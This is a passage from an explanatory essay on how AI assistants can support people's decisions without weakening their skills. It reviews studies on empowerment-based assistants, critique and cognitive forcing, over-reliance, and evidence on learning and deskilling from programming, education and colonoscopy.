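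*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the future, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If the user is equally likely to choose any of four meeting times, and the meeting always takes place at the chosen time, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 0, so empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant removes two of the times, it falls to 1 bit, even if the remaining times are the best ones. If the assistant always books Wednesday whatever the user chooses, it is 0. (The original definition uses the highest value that any pattern of choices could achieve, while recent work often uses the value for the way the person actually behaves.)

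This measure is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. It can try to keep many outcomes within the person's reach and let them decide which to pursue. The action-set method, by contrast, requires scores that reflect the person's goals.

#### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's new training method, Empower, is meant to make an assistant write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has something to decide.

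The method trains the assistant on finished programs. It picks a random point in a program and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows, up to each possible stopping point. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, each given the text before it. The probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.65 and then 0.03 as each piece is added. With a threshold of 1/16, or about 0.06, the assistant would learn to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. A calendar assistant trained this way might write "Could we meet on" and let the user fill in the day.

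The link between predictability and empowerment is fairly loose. If a model can predict what someone will write, their choice carries little information about the future, so empowerment at that point must be low. But a choice that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily have high empowerment. The name of a variable may be hard to predict but make no difference to the program, and the assistant would stop for it just as it would for a major design decision. People may also want to make a predictable choice themselves, such as whether to accept a client's lunch invitation.

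Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant on 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used the same small language model, but one had the Empower training and the other was untrained and limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

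| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (*p* = 0.015). More participants found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference was not significant. These results are good evidence that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and made shorter suggestions. They are weaker evidence for empowerment as a goal, because a simpler assistant that made fewer, shorter suggestions might have done just as well. The comparison doesn't show whether Empower helped people solve the problems.

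A simulation provides some evidence that brevity was not the whole explanation. When another language model played the programmer, the pair solved 17.6% of problems with the Empower-trained assistant and 6.4% with an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens per suggestion. But a simulated programmer may accept or reject suggestions for different reasons than a person would, and all the problems came from programming competitions, where the goal is unusually clear.

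#### Other people's influence

Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The manager gains flexibility, but the rest of the team finds it harder to arrange meetings. The assistant can cause this without hostile intent because its objective takes no account of the other team members.

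Yang and colleagues measured the effect in generated grid worlds, where a user and a bystander each tried to reach their own goals while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way. They trained the assistant to help the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. How often this happened varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same worlds, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage.

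We can't use these percentages to predict how often a real calendar assistant would harm colleagues, because the simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant. A colleague who kept losing the meeting room might complain, book earlier or get an assistant too. A designer could have the assistant maximise the user's empowerment plus λ times the bystander's, which Yang and colleagues mention but don't test. Someone would have to choose λ, and the manager and the rest of the team might well disagree about it.

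## Criticism and teaching in place of recommendations

An assistant that stops writing when it reaches a decision leaves the user to make that decision alone. It could instead help the user think the decision through. Suppose a daughter's school play clashes with Thursday's client meeting, and the user is thinking of seeing the client on Friday afternoon. The assistant could help in at least four ways:

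| Form of help | What the assistant would tell the user |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | See the client on Wednesday at 10:00 |
| Evidence about the user's own idea | For Friday: the client suggested that time. Against: the client has a flight that evening |
| Question | What might make the client cancel on Friday? |
| Taught procedure | Start with whatever can't move, such as a flight or a deadline. List the times that fit around it, and only then compare how convenient they are |

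If Wednesday is a good choice, the recommendation saves the most time. But it leaves out the flight, so a user who knows the client is no longer flying can't correct the mistake. The evidence makes that correction easy, though it only helps someone who already has an idea to test. The question may remind the user of the flight or waste a minute. The procedure takes the most effort to learn, but the user could apply it next month without the assistant.

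### The case for testing the person's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you evidence for and against it, and hardly ever offers an opinion. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Most decision software resembles Bluster, and Miller's argument for making it more like Prudence has four steps:

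1. People often ignore good recommendations and follow bad ones. Explanations do little to prevent this, because many people don't study them.
2. A recommendation fixes attention on one option. It also takes control from the person, who can't choose which options to get feedback on.
3. People naturally make decisions by thinking of a few likely answers and then looking for evidence about each. Good decision makers also look for evidence against the answer they favour.
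4. Software should therefore supply evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to consider, and need not recommend one.

Miller acknowledges that explanations have helped in some experiments, and that the discouraging results come mostly from non-experts with little at stake. To support the claim about good decision makers, Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best performers settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it.

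This is a good reason to show people the weaknesses of their own ideas, but a weaker reason to withhold recommendations, because an assistant could let the user test an idea first and then give its own recommendation. If the assistant is much more accurate than the user, never giving its answer could lead to more mistakes.

Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then examine another condition in the same way.

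One objection is that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Miller replies that evidence about their own ideas gives people more control and fits the way they already think, which is plausible but needs testing. Miller accepts that this kind of help probably takes more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people may like it less. Miller therefore proposes it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore. It might suit the client meeting, but a list of arguments about moving a dental check-up would waste the user's time.

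#### Weighing the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a version of this approach using a measure called weight of evidence. In its basic form, the weight of a piece of evidence *e* for a hypothesis *h* is

log₂ [*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)]

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less likely. Suppose an assistant starts with odds of 4 to 1 that Friday's meeting will go ahead. The client has a flight that evening, which is true of 20% of meetings that go ahead and 60% of those that fall through, so the flight has a weight of −1.6. The client also suggested the time, which is true of 50% of meetings that go ahead and 25% of those that don't, so this has a weight of +1. If the two facts are independent, the odds become 4 × 1/3 × 2, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.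 A user who knows that the client is no longer flying can ignore the −1.6, which raises the probability to 89%.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people given evidence for and against a hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people given recommendations. They were also slightly more likely to reject correct help. These results support Miller's proposal, but also suggest that some of the caution it encourages is misplaced.

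### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they use it. The term comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in a study of 199 people, well before today's AI assistants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds, depending on the design.

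| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people subjected to forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing did not significantly change accuracy across all the questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so an improvement of 19 percentage points on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by only one. Forcing may therefore have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. This is a rough estimate, but Le and colleagues later found the same drawback.

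The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by Need for Cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of the high half who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. In the low half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant, although both halves became better at finding the right ingredient.

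People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those in the high half also trusted them less and were less keen to use them, while the low half rated them about the same as the ordinary designs. The people who benefited most might therefore be the first to switch such a feature off. Miller also objects that forcing only makes Bluster pause before speaking, and the person still gets no help with any option except the one the AI recommends.

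*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing questions on longer work. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

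People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions appeared to do harm, with the odds of accurate feedback less than half those of people who had no questions. The paper recommends asking about assumptions, but its evidence for this is weak because the result reverses with the method of analysis. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

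### Learning which help to give

Since people respond differently to the same help, a program could learn what to offer each person. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models this choice as a Markov decision process, the type of model that Friday used for meetings. The model's state includes the AI's uncertainty and the person's Need for Cognition. The program chooses among four kinds of help, including an explanation without a recommendation and advice on request. It can be rewarded for a correct decision now, for correct answers to later questions that test what the person has learned, or for a combination of the two.

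The program uses Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect from giving help *a* in situation *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor for later rewards. The maximum is over the kinds of help *a*′ that the program could give next.

The best kind of help can depend on what a program is rewarded for. Suppose people given a recommendation are right 90% of the time now and 50% of the time in a later test, while people given only an explanation are right 80% of the time now and 70% later. A program rewarded only for present accuracy would give the recommendation. If both results counted equally, the explanation would be better, with an average accuracy of 75% compared with 70% for the recommendation.

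The program learned from the records of 142 people who made decisions about exercise prescriptions with randomly chosen kinds of help. The researchers then tested it on 316 new people, and later on another 964. In both experiments, the versions trained for accuracy led to more accurate decisions than the other kinds of support and achieved complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. The version trained for learning taught people significantly more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they were low in Need for Cognition.

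Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons: learning gives the program a weaker signal than accuracy does, and none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much, which limited the benefit of choosing better among them. The program's choices also showed that people low in Need for Cognition rarely request advice when it is optional. A designer who puts help behind a button to encourage independent thought may therefore be giving these people no help.

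Few systems choose between kinds of help in this way. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts nine works in which the system learns how to intervene and six that use rules or thresholds, while the rest always intervene in the same way. It concludes that researchers have made more progress on whether an agent should act than on how it should help.

### Teaching a way to plan

People who have learned a good planning procedure don't need an agent to choose their help each time. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, use AI to find such procedures and put them into words. They treat planning as a series of decisions about what to look up next and when to stop. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected value of the final plan, minus the cost of the time and effort spent on finding it. Their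 method has five steps:

1. Researchers model the planning problem as a Markov decision process. Its situations describe what the person has found out so far, and its actions are to look up something else or to stop.
2. An algorithm computes the best strategy for this model.
3. A second algorithm studies examples of the strategy and summarises it as a logical formula, which states when each lookup is worthwhile.
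4. A third algorithm turns the formula into an ordered procedure, with instructions such as "next" and "until".
5. A dictionary that the researchers have written for the task translates the procedure into plain English.

One test problem is a road trip that ends in a city with an airport. Hotels along the way cost $30 to $45 a night. Most airport hotels cost $260 to $380, but one costs $20. Looking up a price costs $10. The resulting advice is to look up the most distant hotels first and stop once the lowest possible price turns up or there are no distant hotels left to check.

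The advice works because looking up a hotel along the way can save at most $15, while finding the cheap airport hotel saves at least $240. With three airport cities, choosing one at random would cost an average of $220 for the last night. Following the advice would cost an average of $40, with $20 for the room and $20 for two lookups. A perfect strategy would cost about $37, because someone who has ruled out two cities doesn't need to check the third, but the advice is easier to state.

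Becker and colleagues first checked whether people could follow such instructions. They gave 42 people the same strategy, either as handwritten steps or as a flowchart for checking each possible lookup. People given the steps followed the strategy in 85.2% of their clicks and took 21.0 seconds per trial, compared with 68.8% and 31.6 seconds for people given the flowchart.

In the main experiment, 109 people planned road trips and chose mortgages, and about half of them had the generated advice on screen. Each mortgage had different interest rates for the first year, the next five years and the 25 years after that. The advice was to check the most distant period first. Becker and colleagues measured far-sightedness by the share of people's early lookups that were for the last stop or the last period.

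| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Road trip: far-sightedness | 35.1% | 63.8% |
| Road trip: budget left, out of 500 | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Mortgage: far-sightedness | 50.8% | 83.3% |
| Mortgage: chose the cheapest | 46.8% | 80.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant, and the improvement is large for two sentences of advice that people were free to ignore. But the researchers designed both tasks so that the most distant consequences mattered most, and the same advice could do harm in other tasks. For example, looking at Friday first is a mistake if the only uncertainty in the user's week is whether tomorrow's meeting will go ahead.

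The experiment also can't show whether people understood the advice or merely obeyed it, since Becker and colleagues did not test them again without it. They do cite an earlier tutoring program that used the same method for computing strategies and improved people's planning in a new environment.

### Language models as critics

A language model can criticise a plan written in someone's own words without needing a formal model of the task. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of criticism with recommendations. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to manage a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. With one assistant, people wrote down their intended trades and reasons, and GPT-4o inserted comments into their text. With the other, they pressed a button and GPT-4o recommended trades. Everyone used both,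 in random order.

Criticism took about twice as long as recommendations (17.5 minutes compared with 8.6), and writing the plan accounted for almost all the extra time. Criticism also required slightly more mental effort. It produced portfolios that were slightly better spread across countries, but recommendations did slightly more to balance portfolios across industries. With so few people and no significance tests, the study gives little reason to think either method led to better decisions.

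People's reactions differed more. After receiving recommendations, 86% felt confident in their decisions, but only 43% were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed. With criticism, both figures were 67%. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have made people overconfident. But satisfaction also depended on invented share prices, so it is a poor measure of how good the decisions were. Ten people preferred criticism and 11 preferred recommendations.

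The interviews reveal a problem for Miller's approach. One participant admitted looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy. People who had already worked out a detailed plan often got little from the comments, while those still deciding found them more useful. A user who has spent an hour rearranging the week around Friday may likewise pay little attention to the client's flight.

Criticism can also come too late for people to use it. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could consult a language model while writing an essay. Given enough time, those who worked alone first and consulted the model later showed less myside bias (the tendency to favour one's own side of an argument) than those who never had access. When time was short, people added only 0.68 arguments on average after gaining access. For the calendar,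 this suggests that the agent should let the user sketch the week first, then comment before the user tells anyone about the changes.

Evidence that the person should always go first is weaker in medicine. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, had each clinician and a customised GPT assess cases independently. The GPT then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and added comments. Clinicians were right 82% of the time when they gave their opinion first and 85% when they saw the AI's first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. Working with the AI clearly helped the clinicians, but they also saw its diagnosis, so its criticism may have contributed little. The trial also shows no sign of complementarity, since clinicians working with the AI scored lower than the AI alone.

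A critic might still be worth the extra time if it left people better at planning without help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) reports two studies of game-like problems, with 139 and 111 people. Those whose assistant explained the current state of the problem tended to do better later without AI, while those whose assistant gave them the next move tended to do worse. Advocates of criticism would expect this, but people who were already struggling may have asked for the next move more often, and would probably have done worse later whatever the assistant told them.

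## When the person depends too much on the agent

A person who gets the next move from an assistant may later plan worse without it, even if every move was good. This lasting dependence can develop without over-reliance, because a user with an excellent assistant might forget how to plan a week without ever having followed bad advice.

### Why agreement does not reveal over-reliance

To rely on an agent is to follow its advice or let it act. Over-reliance has an opposite, under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose two users each get 100 yes-or-no suggestions about whether a calendar entry can move. The assistant is right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and the numbers (invented, like those in the other calendar examples here) show what each user does:

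| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance: careful user 76, careless user 64 | Under-reliance: careful user 4, careless user 16 |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: careful user 4, careless user 16 | Appropriate rejection: careful user 16, careless user 4 |

Both users follow the assistant 80% of the time, but the careful user makes 92 correct decisions and the careless user only 68, because the careless user follows good and bad advice at the same rate. A company that recorded only how often people accept suggestions would see no difference between these users. Mirsky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of maximum acceptance.

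A better measure is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, which is 20% for the careful user and 80% for the careless one. Calculating it requires knowing which advice was wrong. Experimenters can plant errors, but a calendar assistant that moves the wrong meeting may get no feedback about the mistake for weeks, if ever.

Even this measure can mislead if the agent is rarely wrong. A user who accepts everything from an agent that is right 99 times in 100 follows all of its wrong advice, but makes only one mistake in 100 suggestions. Checking all of them to catch that one might not be worth the user's time unless the mistake is serious.

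### Testing for dependence

The numbers in the table don't show what the user could do without the assistant. To find that out, someone has to take the assistant away and see how the user manages.

If a person performs worse without the assistant, that alone does not show that the assistant has changed them. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a person who has changed and one who is only missing a tool. Someone who loses their glasses reads worse even though the glasses did not damage their eyes.

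Suppose the user scores 70 at planning a week before getting the assistant, 85 with its help, and 66 after losing it six months later. Of the 19-point drop, 15 points come from losing a useful tool and four from a decline in the user's own ability. But a similar person who spent those six months planning alone might have improved from 70 to 74. Compared with that person, the user is eight points behind: four from lost skill and four from missed improvement.

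*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines the change in unaided ability as Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, where *K*₀ is ability at the start and *K*₁ is ability after a period of use. In this example, Δ*K* is −4 for the user and +4 for the person who planned alone. A study without a comparison group would find only the −4. In other cases, it could miss the harm entirely, because a learner might improve with an assistant but less than they would have without one.

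Fan's definition of ability includes keeping the skill over time and applying it to new problems. Dependence can also involve readiness, because a user may still be able to plan but no longer willing to try. A person can also keep making an agent's mistakes after losing access to it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a study of medical trainees who kept repeating an AI system's systematic error when they later made decisions without it, although they were slightly more accurate on cases the system had judged correctly.

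### Skills that people do not acquire

The best-known trial, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), compared three ways of practising mathematics at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group used textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full solutions.

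As Fan reports, GPT Base improved students' results on the practice problems by 48%, and GPT Tutor improved them by 127%. On the exam that followed, which students took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as those students. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch".

The harm is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Classmates share a teacher and a timetable, so 1,000 students in 50 classrooms provide less evidence than 1,000 unconnected students would. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the trial and found that the drop in exam scores depended on how the analysis accounted for this grouping. The contrast between practice and exam results is more certain. GPT Tutor greatly improved practice scores but led to no detectable gain in the exam, so a teacher who saw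 only the practice results would have greatly overestimated how much the students had learned.

#### Taking the assistant away without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers gave some people, chosen at random, access to GPT-5 while they solved problems, then removed it without warning and had everyone solve three more problems alone. People could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a measure of giving up.

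| | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions, so the exclusions removed many more people who were weak at fractions from the group without AI. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to six. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

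In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. Later, working without AI, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had used it for hints and 77% for people who had never had it. The three groups had done about equally well in the opening test. But people chose how to use the AI, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

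These experiments also can't show lasting dependence, because they tested people immediately after taking the AI away. Some people may have done worse because they were annoyed at losing it or needed a few minutes to get back into the work. There is strong evidence that brief help can make the next few minutes of unaided work worse, but only weak evidence about what happens after a year.

#### Professionals learning something new

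*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial in which 52 experienced programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

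The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while a typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned partly by fixing those extra errors.

The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant. Four people had it write everything, finished fastest, and scored an average of 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They scored 65% and took only about two and a half minutes longer. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. The groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the pattern only suggests which ways of using one might work better. The quiz also came within about an hour of the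 first task, and the participants had no job that required them to know Trio.

#### A trial in which AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI while studying and writing scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

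The difference may have arisen because both groups had the same limited time, so students with AI could use the time they saved on writing to read. It may also have arisen because most of them used the AI to explain things. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with it, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Those who had it do the work submitted better essays on the day, but their advantage had disappeared a week later when they wrote without it. This comparison is weaker than the main one because students chose how to use the AI, as in the other trials.

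Access to AI does not seem to have one fixed effect on learning. The results fit the idea that people learn less when the agent does the part of the work they needed to practise, but none of these trials directly controlled who did the thinking. Fan makes the same point about the wider evidence.

#### Planning, and longer periods

Evidence about planning itself is scarce. The closest comes from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles. People worked alone, then could request AI help, and then worked alone again. In the last phase, those who had requested help averaged 3.42 correct answers per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The people who asked for help may have been weaker from the start, so the AI may not have caused the gap. The study did find that performance with AI was consistently an overestimate of how well the same people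 would do without it. Similarly, several weeks planned well with an agent don't show that the user could plan the next one alone.

Longer studies are also mixed. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial mathematics platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Fan reports that students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and that their later scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. This would fit with students using AI to answer and learning less, but nobody assigned them to use it, and other things changed in those years. Contractor and Reyes, however, cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of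 senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones.

### Skills that people lose

Most of the people in these studies were learning. An experienced planner who hands their calendar to an agent risks losing a skill they already have. The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which they then used on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at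 least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A drop that large would matter to patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the colon, which can strongly affect how much they find.

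On days when the AI was on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before its introduction. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is another reason for caution. If the tool helps doctors find adenomas, as earlier trials indicated, a lower rate even with its help could mean that the patients had changed, or that doctors had become less careful whether the AI was on or off.

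A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

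The studies tested different things, so this is not quite a failed replication. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Or the Polish drop may have had little to do with AI. The tool did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more growths, so they may never have depended on it. Among the less experienced doctors, normal improvement over many months could have hidden some loss of skill.

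*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills in only one study, the Polish one. Given this and the Norwegian results, it is reasonable to worry that AI causes a lasting loss of skill among experts, but there is little evidence of it yet. There is considerably better evidence that AI can stop learners from acquiring a skill.

### The irony of automation

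Losing a skill matters most if the person still needs it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and other automated plants. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets out of practice because the machine does the work. The failures are also likely to be unusual cases, so handling them takes more skill than the routine job did, and the person has had less chance to develop it.

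A calendar user is in the same position once the assistant plans every week. The user no longer works out which meetings depend on which, or learns that a particular client always runs late, but still has to notice from a finished schedule that Thursday won't work. The programming trial suggests this may happen even to people who are new to a task, since the group with AI was weakest at debugging, the skill it would most need to check AI-written code. Even a user who has kept the skill may have stopped reading the approval prompts.

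Automation can improve the overall result even if it makes the user worse at catching mistakes. Suppose the assistant at first makes 20 mistakes in every 100 changes and the user catches 15, so five get through. A few years later it makes only two in 100, but the user is out of practice and catches a quarter of them, so on average 1.5 get through. The user would be worse off only if the remaining mistakes each did more than about three times as much harm as the old ones. That could happen if the assistant now handled dental check-ups perfectly and made mistakes only with important clients.

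The user's check does become less useful. It used to stop 30 mistakes in every 200 changes, and now it stops one. An organisation that still relies on that check for safety gets very little protection from it. The organisation could keep the user in practice or find another safeguard, such as a second program that checks the first.

### When dependence does harm

People often depend on tools and other people without anyone objecting. Someone with a good map doesn't memorise the roads, few accountants do long division by hand, and a manager may not know how a trusted colleague books the travel. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce mental work. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that it can be a sensible adaptation. Some philosophers go further and argue that a notebook or device can, under the right conditions, be part of a person's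 thinking, which would make testing people without their tools a bit like testing them without their memory.

So the loss of an unaided skill isn't enough to make dependence harmful. Three questions help to separate the harmless cases from the others:

| What the person depends on | Would they endorse it on reflection? | Might the help vanish? | Must they check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator, for an accountant | Almost certainly | Hardly ever | Only for typing mistakes |
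| A phone's map, on a mountain | Perhaps not in bad weather | Yes, if the battery dies | Yes, a wrong path can be dangerous |
| A colleague who books the travel | Usually | Yes, if the colleague leaves | Rarely, since the colleague answers for it |
| An assistant that plans the week | Depends on the person | Yes, in an outage or if the service changes | Yes, if the user answers for its mistakes |

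Endorsement matters because people may reasonably want to spend their effort elsewhere. A user who hates planning and would rather spend the time with their children hasn't made a mistake by forgetting how to do it. But reflection only helps if the person knows what they are giving up. Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group realised only after taking the quiz that they had been "lazy", and said they wished they had paid more attention. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite research in which people using a language model reasoned better but judged their own performance poorly. But in Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who had not used it were too optimistic.

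A person's endorsement of their own dependence also isn't enough when someone else bears the risk. A doctor might be happy to depend on a detection tool, but that dependence could harm a patient who has a colonoscopy on a day when the tool is off.

The risk of losing the assistant's help is easy to exaggerate. Suppose staying in practice takes half an hour a week, or 26 hours a year. If the assistant fails on two days a year, and an unpractised user loses three extra hours each time, practice would save only six hours a year, so it would make more sense to keep a printed copy of the calendar. Practice becomes worthwhile if the failure is likely to come when the user most needs help, as on the mountain, or if relearning the skill would take months.

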